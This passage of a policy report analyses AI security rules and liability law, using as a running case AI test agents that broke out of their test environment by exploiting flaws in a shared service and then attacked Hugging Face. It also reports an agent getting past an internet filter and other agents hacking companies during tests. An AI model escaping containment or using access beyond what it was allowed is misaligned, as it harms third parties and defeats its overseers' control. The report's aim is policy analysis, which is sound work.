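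The ministry sent the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for an international standard. ETSI (2025) published a first version that April with 13 principles, divided into 72 items that a company can track. It adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards.

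The standard's wording distinguishes requirements from recommendations. For example, developers "shall" publish a policy for handling reports of security flaws, but only "should" use independent security testers. Even the requirements bind a company only if a law or contract refers to the standard.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding. It covers hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and must provide security updates for a stated support period. The most serious breaches can cost them €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

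The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must submit a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident.

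Makers of older products must also report under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, but its design rules will generally apply to those products only after a substantial modification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. These makers don't have to search their old products for flaws. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on the act in July, but Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance is not binding.

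The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers an AI program that a customer installs, but usually not a chatbot that people use only through a website. Online services can instead fall under NIS 2, an EU directive on the security of important organizations, which the act complements, according to Matheson's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

Two articles of the EU AI Act impose cybersecurity duties. Article 15 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to protect the systems against threats including poisoned data and manipulated inputs. Lawmakers have postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55, which already applies, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

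The United States has no equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. NIST writes voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 it published a preliminary draft profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. The draft covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and protection against attacks that use AI. Earlier that year, NIST proposed separate sets of controls for AI developers and for companies that use agents. The NIST standards in Senator Cantwell's framework could give such guidance legal force.

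The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, started a Secure by Design program in 2023. The program lost its two leaders in April 2025, and CISA lost about a third of its staff that year. In January 2026, the White House budget office ended a government-wide requirement that software suppliers attest to secure development practices before selling to federal agencies. Individual agencies may still ask for an attestation.

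### Protecting model weights

The best-known standard for protecting model weights comes from the research organization RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts to define five security levels (SL1 to SL5), according to the attackers a system should be able to withstand. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures added |
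|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, insider-threat program, two independent security layers |
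| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

Adding independent layers of protection improves security because their chances of failure multiply. If each layer has a one-in-ten chance of failing against a certain attacker, two layers will both fail one time in 100, and four will all fail one time in 10,000. This calculation is wrong if the layers share a server or password, because a single fault can then defeat them all.

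RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could do much to hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

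Nobody outside the AI companies can say with confidence which security level (SL) they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but stressed that the companies do not publish this information. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, by multipliercg, reports that the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn the highest level, SL5, into a standard that companies could adopt.

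Protecting a model's weights does not protect the knowledge used to build it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), explains that algorithmic improvements halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief who learned the latest methods could save years of work. These methods exist in code, documents and people's heads, and someone can reveal one in a short conversation.

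The report defines five more levels for protecting such knowledge, mainly by limiting how much of it any one person or system holds. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. A law that imposed these measures would interfere with ordinary research far more than a law on securing model weights.

Few rules set a minimum level of security, even for model weights. SB 53 leaves the level of protection to the developer, while the FRONTIER Act's requirements for safety frameworks could include such a minimum.

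The EU goes further by requiring companies that sign its Code of Practice to set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state outside attackers, which is close to RAND's SL3. The Code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Keeping agents inside a test environment

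RAND wrote its security levels to protect model weights from theft, but some of the reasoning also applies to test environments, which have to keep agents in. At SL3, RAND advises companies to assume that attackers may be insiders or may know of unreported flaws. Both assumptions were true of OpenAI's agents in July.

OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents by running them in separate containers, which are walled-off spaces on a server, and using network rules to block direct access to the internet. But these controls all relied on Artifactory, a shared service that the containers could reach and that could itself reach the outside. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to take it over and escape.

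Monitoring did not make up for the weak isolation. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. This response would have satisfied a law that required only monitoring.

OpenAI has since banned direct and indirect internet access for high-risk tests, except through a controlled service that some work requires. It now also requires high-risk code to run behind two independent layers of network controls and in virtual machines, which isolate the code more strongly from the host computer. When an alert indicates a serious breach, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

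These promises read like a regulation, but OpenAI wrote them and decides whether it has kept them. On 20 September, less than a month after the company published them, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter. Some of the changes were still in progress when OpenAI announced them, so the episode does not show that the completed design would fail. It is still a good reason to have an outsider check the work.

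Making isolation a legal duty is difficult. The ETSI standard requires dedicated environments for developing and adjusting models, with technical controls to enforce separation. But its main example is about keeping private training data from spreading, and it barely covers agents that try to escape. Cantwell's framework addresses escapes directly but has no bill text yet.

### Does building security in work?

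The strongest evidence on secure design comes from ordinary software. Memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory that it should not touch, are common in code written in C and C++. Languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Google began writing much of its new Android code in safer languages around 2019. It reported that the number of memory-safety flaws found in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent. In 2025 the share fell below 20 per cent.

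The flaws also matter for AI security, since agents used one of this type against Hugging Face in July. Google controlled the code and had years to replace it. No phone owner could have made that change, which is the main argument for placing the duty on makers. But nobody has found a similar change that would remove prompt injection from a language model.

The evidence that voluntary promises work is weaker. In May 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's pledge to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multifactor authentication and fewer default passwords. By the end of 2024, more than 250 had signed. Companies reported their own progress in different ways, and nobody audited the results.

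Amazon's cloud business, one of the pledge's first signatories, said that more than 750,000 customers turned on multifactor authentication for their main accounts between April and October 2024. Amazon started to require it for many of those accounts over the same months, so the figure is better evidence for the effect of changing a default than for the effect of signing a pledge.

Secure design matters more as the time to repair flaws shrinks. RAND describes criminals who attacked organizations between 2015 and 2018 through flaws that had become known between 2010 and 2012. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a newly patched flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. That was before AI models could find many flaws by themselves. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in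 Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

Defenders benefit when they receive the results first, as Mozilla did but OpenAI did not in July. OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog, its maker, on 6 July, but by 8 July agents were escaping the test environment through a second flaw. A duty to install patches quickly would not have helped, because no patch for the second flaw existed. The test environment needed to stay safe even after an agent had broken into one part of it.

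### Checklists, outcomes and costs

A rule can list the measures a company must take, or it can state a result and let the company decide how to achieve it. According to RAND, a company can follow a flexible framework and remain insecure, while a detailed one can focus the company on a standard list instead of its own weaknesses. The July case illustrates the problem with checklists, since OpenAI could truthfully have ticked boxes for separate containers, blocked internet access and network monitoring.

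An outcome rule might require that an agent not reach outside systems, even if it takes over a supporting service. OpenAI would have broken that rule, but an inspector could have shown this in advance only by trying to break out. Outcome rules therefore work best when companies can afford regular simulated attacks and officials have the skill to judge them. For a small company with a simple chatbot, a short checklist is cheaper and covers the most common mistakes. A law could reasonably apply the two approaches to different companies.

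Cost is a concern for small companies and open-source projects. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially and places lighter duties on "stewards", the organizations that support open-source projects. TechTarget notes that stewards must also follow the reporting rules, but authorities cannot fine them. Authorities also cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, though they can for other breaches.

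The exemptions may not solve the problem of software producers not knowing the rules. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by two open-source organizations in which 66 per cent of software producers were unfamiliar with the act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells security products, so it has an interest in alarming its readers, but it did not carry out the survey.

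Duties to secure model weights would cost small companies little, because the expensive security levels are meant for the few companies that train frontier models. The duties would not apply to weights that a developer has already published, since RAND sees no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download. Large developers, however, would have to compromise on productivity and convenience to meet RAND's higher levels, and experts disagreed most about the measures that would disrupt research.

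A stronger objection is that no known design removes prompt injection. A law requiring AI products to be free of it would effectively ban most agents, while a law requiring only "appropriate" protection could let companies do very little and claim to comply.

A better rule would limit the harm a prompt injection can do. Simon Willison warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and a way to send information out, because an attacker can then steal the data with a single injection. A law could require makers to block that combination by default, or to get the user's approval before an agent sends data or spends money. Approval is imperfect, since people who see many requests stop reading them, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission in UK AISI's tests. But makers can comply with such a rule today, and inspectors can check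 whether they do.

The ETSI standard allows for some risk remaining whatever controls a company applies. Developers must tell the businesses that run their systems about threats they cannot resolve, and those businesses must tell users. This disclosure can help a hospital decide whether to let an agent read its email, but it is less useful to an individual, who may have no safer product to choose.

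The instructions and software around a model can also reduce bad behaviour when there is no attacker. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and tools from its commercial coding product could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. If this result from OpenAI's own testing holds up, the company had effective protections in its products that it had not applied internally.

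### Who had a duty in July?

The table applies the main rules to the two companies as if each rule had been in force in July.

| Rule | OpenAI, which ran the test | Hugging Face, which the agents attacked |
|---|---|---|
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary; call for separate environments and minimal permissions | Voluntary; could apply to it as a custodian of data for AI |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No, because a test environment is not a product on sale | Mostly no, because its website is a service |
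| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes for models on the EU market; doubtful for the unreleased research model | No |
| SB 53 | Had to describe and follow its own safeguards | No |
| Cantwell framework | Possibly, depending on the bill's text | No |

None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to build a test environment that its agents could not leave. The British code and the ETSI standard state that they are not designed for academics whose systems will never be deployed. That exclusion probably would not have covered OpenAI, which is a company, although its research model was never meant for deployment either. Article 55 protects the model and its infrastructure, so a provider might not breach it if an agent attacks a third party without moving the model's weights.

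The Hugging Face intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two faults in the site's upload-processing software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI reports that credentials for other parts of Hugging Face's systems were then taken from the processing servers.

A site that accepts files from strangers should assume that some are hostile and process them on machines that hold nothing worth stealing. NIS 2 might impose this duty on Hugging Face if it counts as a cloud provider in the EU. The agents also found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset on the site. The users were responsible for exposing them, but a platform can scan for exposed credentials and cancel them automatically.

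These weaknesses do not excuse OpenAI, which ran the test. It knew that its agents were skilled at breaking into computers, and it was the only company that could have stopped the test, while Hugging Face had to defend against every possible attacker. Liability law would determine whether either company owes compensation for poor security.

JFrog would have been the company most clearly covered by the Cyber Resilience Act, provided that it sells Artifactory in the EU. If the reporting duty had begun by July, OpenAI's message of 6 July would probably have started the 24-hour reporting period. But the act defines an exploited flaw as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and its drafters probably did not have in mind an AI agent trying to pass a test, so JFrog might have argued that the period had not started.

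## Liability for harm caused by AI

A company that secures its test environment poorly may have to compensate the people it harms, even if no AI law specified how to build the environment. American courts decide such claims mainly under tort law, the general law of compensation for injury, which judges in each state have developed case by case.

Some officials would rather rely on liability law than write new safety rules, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's new AI task force warned developers to remedy "any and all harm" from such incidents or face unspecified consequences. But Eastland found few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful its developer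 must be.

### What a victim must prove

The usual claim is negligence. The victim must prove four things, which Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists in an account of a discussion for congressional staff:

- Duty: the defendant owed the victim reasonable care.
- Breach: the defendant did not take that care.
- Causation: the breach led to the harm, and the harm was a foreseeable kind of result.
- Damage: the victim suffered a loss that the law recognizes.

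American courts sometimes decide what care was reasonable by using a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a defendant is careless if it skipped a precaution whose cost (*B*) was less than the probability of the accident it would have prevented (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*).

In a product liability claim, the victim must show that the product had a defect in its manufacture, design or warnings. The victim need not have bought the product. In many states, a victim who alleges a design defect must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. This makes design claims similar to negligence claims, because both depend on what the company could reasonably have done differently.

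Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this standard to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The victim still has to prove causation and damage.

### When a developer's own agents do the harm

Hugging Face would have a good argument that OpenAI breached a duty of care. OpenAI ran agents skilled at hacking, with reduced safeguards, in an environment from which agents had already escaped in May. Stronger isolation would probably have cost little compared with the risk. American courts usually would not let a jury treat OpenAI's later improvements as proof of negligence, because that could discourage companies from making repairs. Causation should be easy to prove, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents were responsible.

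Damage could be the hardest element to prove. Many states do not let people recover purely financial losses caused by a stranger's negligence. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue the gas company for lost income alone. Hugging Face could argue that the agents had damaged its servers and data, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

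OpenAI could not escape a negligence claim by saying that the agents acted on their own, because the claim concerns the company's own conduct. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, made a similar point at the event Keith covered, saying that lawyers will go after the company rather than the model.

Hugging Face might also compare the agents to employees, whose employer pays for wrongs they commit at work. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that this kind of liability requires the employee to have committed a tort, and software has no legal duties to breach. The law professor Daniel Gervais and the researcher John Nay propose that courts weigh five factors, including how persistently an agent pursued a goal, to decide whether to treat its conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. Their proposal, summarized in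 Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, could help with claims that require intent, but it is not yet a recognized legal test.

A product liability claim would be weak, because most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never sold. A strict liability claim is arguable, because few companies run hacking agents with reduced safeguards and the activity may stay dangerous even with reasonable care. However, courts have mostly reserved strict liability for physical harm, and a completely isolated network might have made the test safe.

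### When a criminal uses the model

Suppose a criminal uses a commercial AI model to break into a hospital's network and lock its records. The emergency room closes, and a patient dies on the way to another hospital. The criminal is liable but may be abroad, unidentified or unable to pay damages, so the hospital and the patient's family might also sue the model's developer.

Victims suing an AI developer would first have to establish that it owed them a duty. Courts generally don't require a company to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but they make exceptions, such as when the company's own conduct increased the danger. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the terrorist group had used their ordinary services. That case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but a developer would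 make a similar argument about a general-purpose model.

Causation would also be difficult to prove. A careless company can still be liable for harm caused by a criminal if the crime was foreseeable, and Anthropic's 2025 report of a hacking campaign that used its model makes further attacks easy to foresee. But the developer could argue that the criminal would have done the same damage with another model. If a similar model was free to download, the victims might be unable to prove otherwise.

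The family would have a stronger claim than the hospital on damage, since a death clearly counts, while the hospital's losses might be purely financial. If the hospital had not fixed known flaws, a court could also assign it part of the blame.

In a product liability suit, the family could argue that weak safeguards were a design defect. They would have to identify a better design, such as a filter that a competitor already used and that would probably have blocked the attack. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The family could cite this as evidence that developers know their safeguards can fail, while the developer could cite it as evidence that a perfect alternative may not exist.

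| Standard | Hugging Face break-in | Attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Strong on breach and causation; financial loss may not count | Duty and causation uncertain; a patient's injury or death counts |
| Product defect | Weak, because OpenAI never sold the research model | Possible, if a better safeguard was available |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | Arguable, but mainly for physical harm | Unlikely for a widely used, general-purpose product |

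The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress require developers to test for capabilities that criminals could misuse and to install safeguards that users cannot easily remove. This would help the family, who would no longer have to persuade a court that developers have such a duty.

### What "clarifying" liability can mean

Politicians who promise to clarify liability may mean stating who pays, making a victim's case easier to prove, or changing the standard that companies must meet. Clarifying liability may not help victims. According to The Fulcrum, the Trump administration's national framework would clarify that a developer is not responsible when a third party misuses its tools, which would defeat the claims of the hospital and the patient's family.

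On 7 October 2026, Representative Trahan released a draft with the opposite aim, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (Targeted News Service). Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face was such a third party because it had no contract with OpenAI for the tests. Whether the draft would change the liability standard depends on whether victims would still have to prove carelessness.

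The AI LEAD Act, which Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would do all three. Hawley compares AI with a defective toy car, whose maker an injured child's parents can sue, according to Sen. Josh Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* treats AI systems as products and makes a developer liable in four situations:

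1. It designed the system without reasonable care.
2. It gave inadequate instructions or warnings.
3. The system did not live up to an express promise.
4. The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

In the fourth situation, the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care". A court could also infer a design defect without proof of a specific fault if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not solely the result of other causes. Victims would normally have to identify a reasonable alternative design, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the bill does not define this phrase.

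A deployer (a business or person that uses the system or offers it to others) would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. This would give deployers a reason to choose developers that can pay damages.

The AI LEAD Act would help the hospital patient's family more than it would help Hugging Face. The family could argue that hacking is a foreseeable misuse. Hugging Face might not be able to sue at all, because the bill gives that right to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. A court might still let a company sue, since the bill elsewhere defines a claimant to include companies. But the design and defect tests also refer to the time of "sale or distribution", and the research model was never sold or distributed.

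Hawley wrote a second bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with Democrat Chris Murphy, and they announced it on 1 October 2026. It addresses hacking by AI agents, where it is hard to prove the intent that existing law generally requires. The bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and they did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

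OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew, because it was testing the agents' hacking ability. The dispute would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. A criminal penalty is severe when a company only had "reason to know", and speakers at the event Keith covered warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer whose agent broke the law.

Senator Blackburn's 2026 draft bill combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims much as the AI LEAD Act does, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The Democrats' plans for the new Congress do not yet include a specific liability bill, according to EconoTimes. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has asked for AI liability rules.

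The European Union has settled more of these questions. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the victim cannot prove carelessness. The new directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence once a victim has presented a plausible claim. If a company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

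Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for any professional purpose. An injured patient in Europe might therefore have a claim against the model's developer, but the hospital and Hugging Face would have to rely on national law.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, to help with some of these other claims, those that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused a system's harmful output, though the victim would still have had to prove the fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. National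 law in each of the 27 member states still governs fault-based claims.

| Proposal | Who pays | Easier proof | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers whose agents cause harm | Intended to make suits easier | Depends on the final text | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers; some deployers | Defect may be inferred | Adds strict liability for defects | Senate bill |
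| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers of hacking agents | Not in the announced plan | Recklessness for operators; reasonable safeguards for developers | Announced October 2026 |
| Democrats' plans for 2027 | May clarify company responsibility | Undecided | Undecided | No specific bill |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Disclosure orders and presumptions | Strict liability for defects | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
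| EU AI Liability Directive | No new category of defendant | Disclosure orders and a presumption of causation | Fault | Withdrawn |

Contracts can make it less clear who is liable. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its system's mistakes. Such terms do not stop outsiders from suing the provider, but they can leave the customer with no remedy against it. The AI LEAD Act would void unreasonable limits on liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto other businesses.

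### The deterrence argument

Hawley predicted at a Senate hearing that companies would pay more attention to training their models if they were held responsible for what their agents did, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1.0 to 0.4 per cent. The expected harm to society falls by $6 million, from $10 million to $4 million. That is more than the precaution costs, so it is worth taking. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will reach the same conclusion.

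A company with $200 million in assets will not spend $3 million on a safety measure that lowers its expected liability payment by only $1.2 million, from $2 million to $0.8 million. The reduction is this small because the company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

The calculation has a general form. A developer under strict liability that cares only about money will take a precaution if

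*c* < *q* × Δ*p* × min(*H*, *A*)

where *c* is the cost of the precaution, Δ*p* the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* the harm and *A* the company's assets. The term *q* is the chance that victims will identify the company, sue and win. If *q* is 1, a company needs at least $500 million in assets before the precaution in the example pays for itself.

A negligence rule changes the result slightly, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. The precaution then saves the small company its whole expected payment of $2 million, which is still less than the precaution costs. Only a company with more than $300 million in assets would save money by taking the precaution.

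Leading developers have far more than that. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November would cover a $1 billion judgment many times over, so limited assets weaken its incentives only when the harm is extreme. If the accident in the example would cost $1 trillion, the same reduction in risk is worth $6 billion to society but only $486 million to a company with $81 billion. The company would turn down a $1 billion precaution, even though its benefit to society would far exceed its cost.

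For smaller harms, a large developer's incentive depends more on *q*. If victims of the $1 billion accident had less than a 50% chance of winning, the $3 million precaution would cost the developer more than it saved under strict liability, however rich the company was. Rules that make harm easier to prove therefore matter even for developers that can afford any likely judgment. Prison sentences, which Murphy says company heads could face under his bill with Hawley, deter regardless of the company's assets, but prosecutors have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

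### AI in court so far

A few AI cases give some idea of how high *q* might be. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger a few hundred dollars in compensation because its website chatbot had given the passenger wrong information about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over her son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let a product liability claim proceed in 2025. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the court ruled that the app could be a product and that her claims concerned its design rather than its expressive content. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app was defective.

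In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host, Mark Walters, to embezzlement. The court noted that OpenAI had warned about errors and tried to reduce them, and it found no proof of negligence or damage. A developer may therefore defeat a claim by showing that it took ordinary precautions, even if its model made a serious mistake.

A Florida jury reached a different result that year in a case against Tesla over a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver was using Autopilot. The jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla contested the verdict. Driver-assistance software differs from a language model, but the case shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible for a user's misconduct.

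*St. Clair v. X.AI* is closer to the hospital example. The plaintiff says a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexual images at users' request. She sued the developer, and her complaint does not name the users. Her claims include design defect, negligence and public nuisance, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026). A ruling could clarify how far a developer is liable for what users ask its model to do.

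Developers probably cannot rely on Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. According to *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026), the law is generally thought not to cover text that a company's own model generates.

California's Attorney General brought the main lawsuit over the July break-in. A public-nuisance claim by the state avoids some of Hugging Face's difficulties, because the state does not have to show that it lost money itself. But any penalty would not compensate Hugging Face.

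Other potential claimants include three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during tests in May and 53 ChatGPT users whose images OpenAI's agents leaked, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Many such victims may decide that their losses are too small to justify suing a large company, and each such decision lowers *q*.

### Does liability make people more careful?

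Medicine provides the most evidence, and it is mixed. In 2020, Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between the risk of malpractice suits and the quality of care. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared patients in American military hospitals who could sue with active-duty service members, who could not. Doctors spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to them. Some of the extra care that doctors give under threat of a lawsuit therefore seems to be wasted.

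Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospital safety gradually worsened in five states that limited malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005, compared with states that had not changed their rules. They measured safety by avoidable events such as infections and surgical injuries.

Doctors usually have insurance, and their premiums depend little on their own record, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit. A frontier developer facing a very large claim might have to pay much of it directly. The medical studies may therefore understate the effect of liability on AI companies.

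Liability can also affect victims' behaviour. In 1994 Congress largely ended manufacturers' liability once a small plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely when a plane passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they had less chance of compensation. The result may apply to a business that can supervise its own AI agents, but it is less relevant to Hugging Face, which could do nothing to make OpenAI's tests safer.

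Liability can also reduce useful innovation. After failed jaw implants led to lawsuits against companies that had supplied the raw materials, some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new implant patents fell sharply as a result, although the suppliers' own inventing hardly changed. Frontier developers resemble those suppliers because many businesses build on their models. A developer that feared lawsuits over hospital software might refuse to serve hospitals. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues more broadly that the AI LEAD Act would set American AI back.

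AI companies have changed their products while facing lawsuits. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, before it settled with Garcia. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company then, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason for the change.

### Slow courts, hidden causes and losses too large to pay

Courts work slowly. The oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and the Supreme Court did not settle the punitive damages until 2008, when it limited them to about $500 million, down from the jury's $5 billion. An AI model may be obsolete within a year of its release, so a judgment about its design could come after several newer generations of models have been released.

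Liability can influence a company before any judgment, since the company has to consider possible claims when it designs a test. Courts can also act early by ordering a company to stop, and the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley–Murphy bill would both let attorneys general seek such orders. But how quickly courts rule still matters if developers expect to have spent the profits or gone bankrupt by then.

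Victims may never learn what caused the harm. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor, suggests tracing an AI system's behaviour through five layers of human choices: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions, and monitoring after release (The Brighter Side of News, *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*). In the July case, a court using this approach would examine the test's scoring, the reduced safeguards, the shared login and the ignored alerts.

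The developer has most of the records for such an inquiry. American plaintiffs can demand documents once a lawsuit has begun, and the EU directive gives European victims a similar right, but both must first identify whom to sue. Hugging Face waited five days to learn whose agents had attacked it, and a smaller victim might never have found out. Incident reports that governments pass on to victims would help more at this stage than changing the standard of liability.

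Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Compulsory insurance can increase the amount of harm that liability covers, but only up to a point. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers in advance, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have ended in catastrophe. Suppose a type of failure causes $10 million in damage 999 times out of 1,000, and $100 billion once. The average cost is about $110 million per failure. If courts added $100 million to each ordinary award, developers would pay roughly the full expected cost before the catastrophe happened.

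Weil's idea gives companies a reason to prevent a catastrophe, even if they could not survive one. However, judges would have to estimate a probability that experts cannot measure well. American law would also need to change, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. The Supreme Court has also held that they should rarely reach ten times the compensation, the ratio in this example, and that a jury may not use them to punish harm to people outside the case.

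Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot monitor how people use a copy or withdraw it if something goes wrong. The AI LEAD Act would excuse a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but only if the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated the change. People routinely remove the safeguards from open models, so a court could find that the developer should have anticipated the removal.

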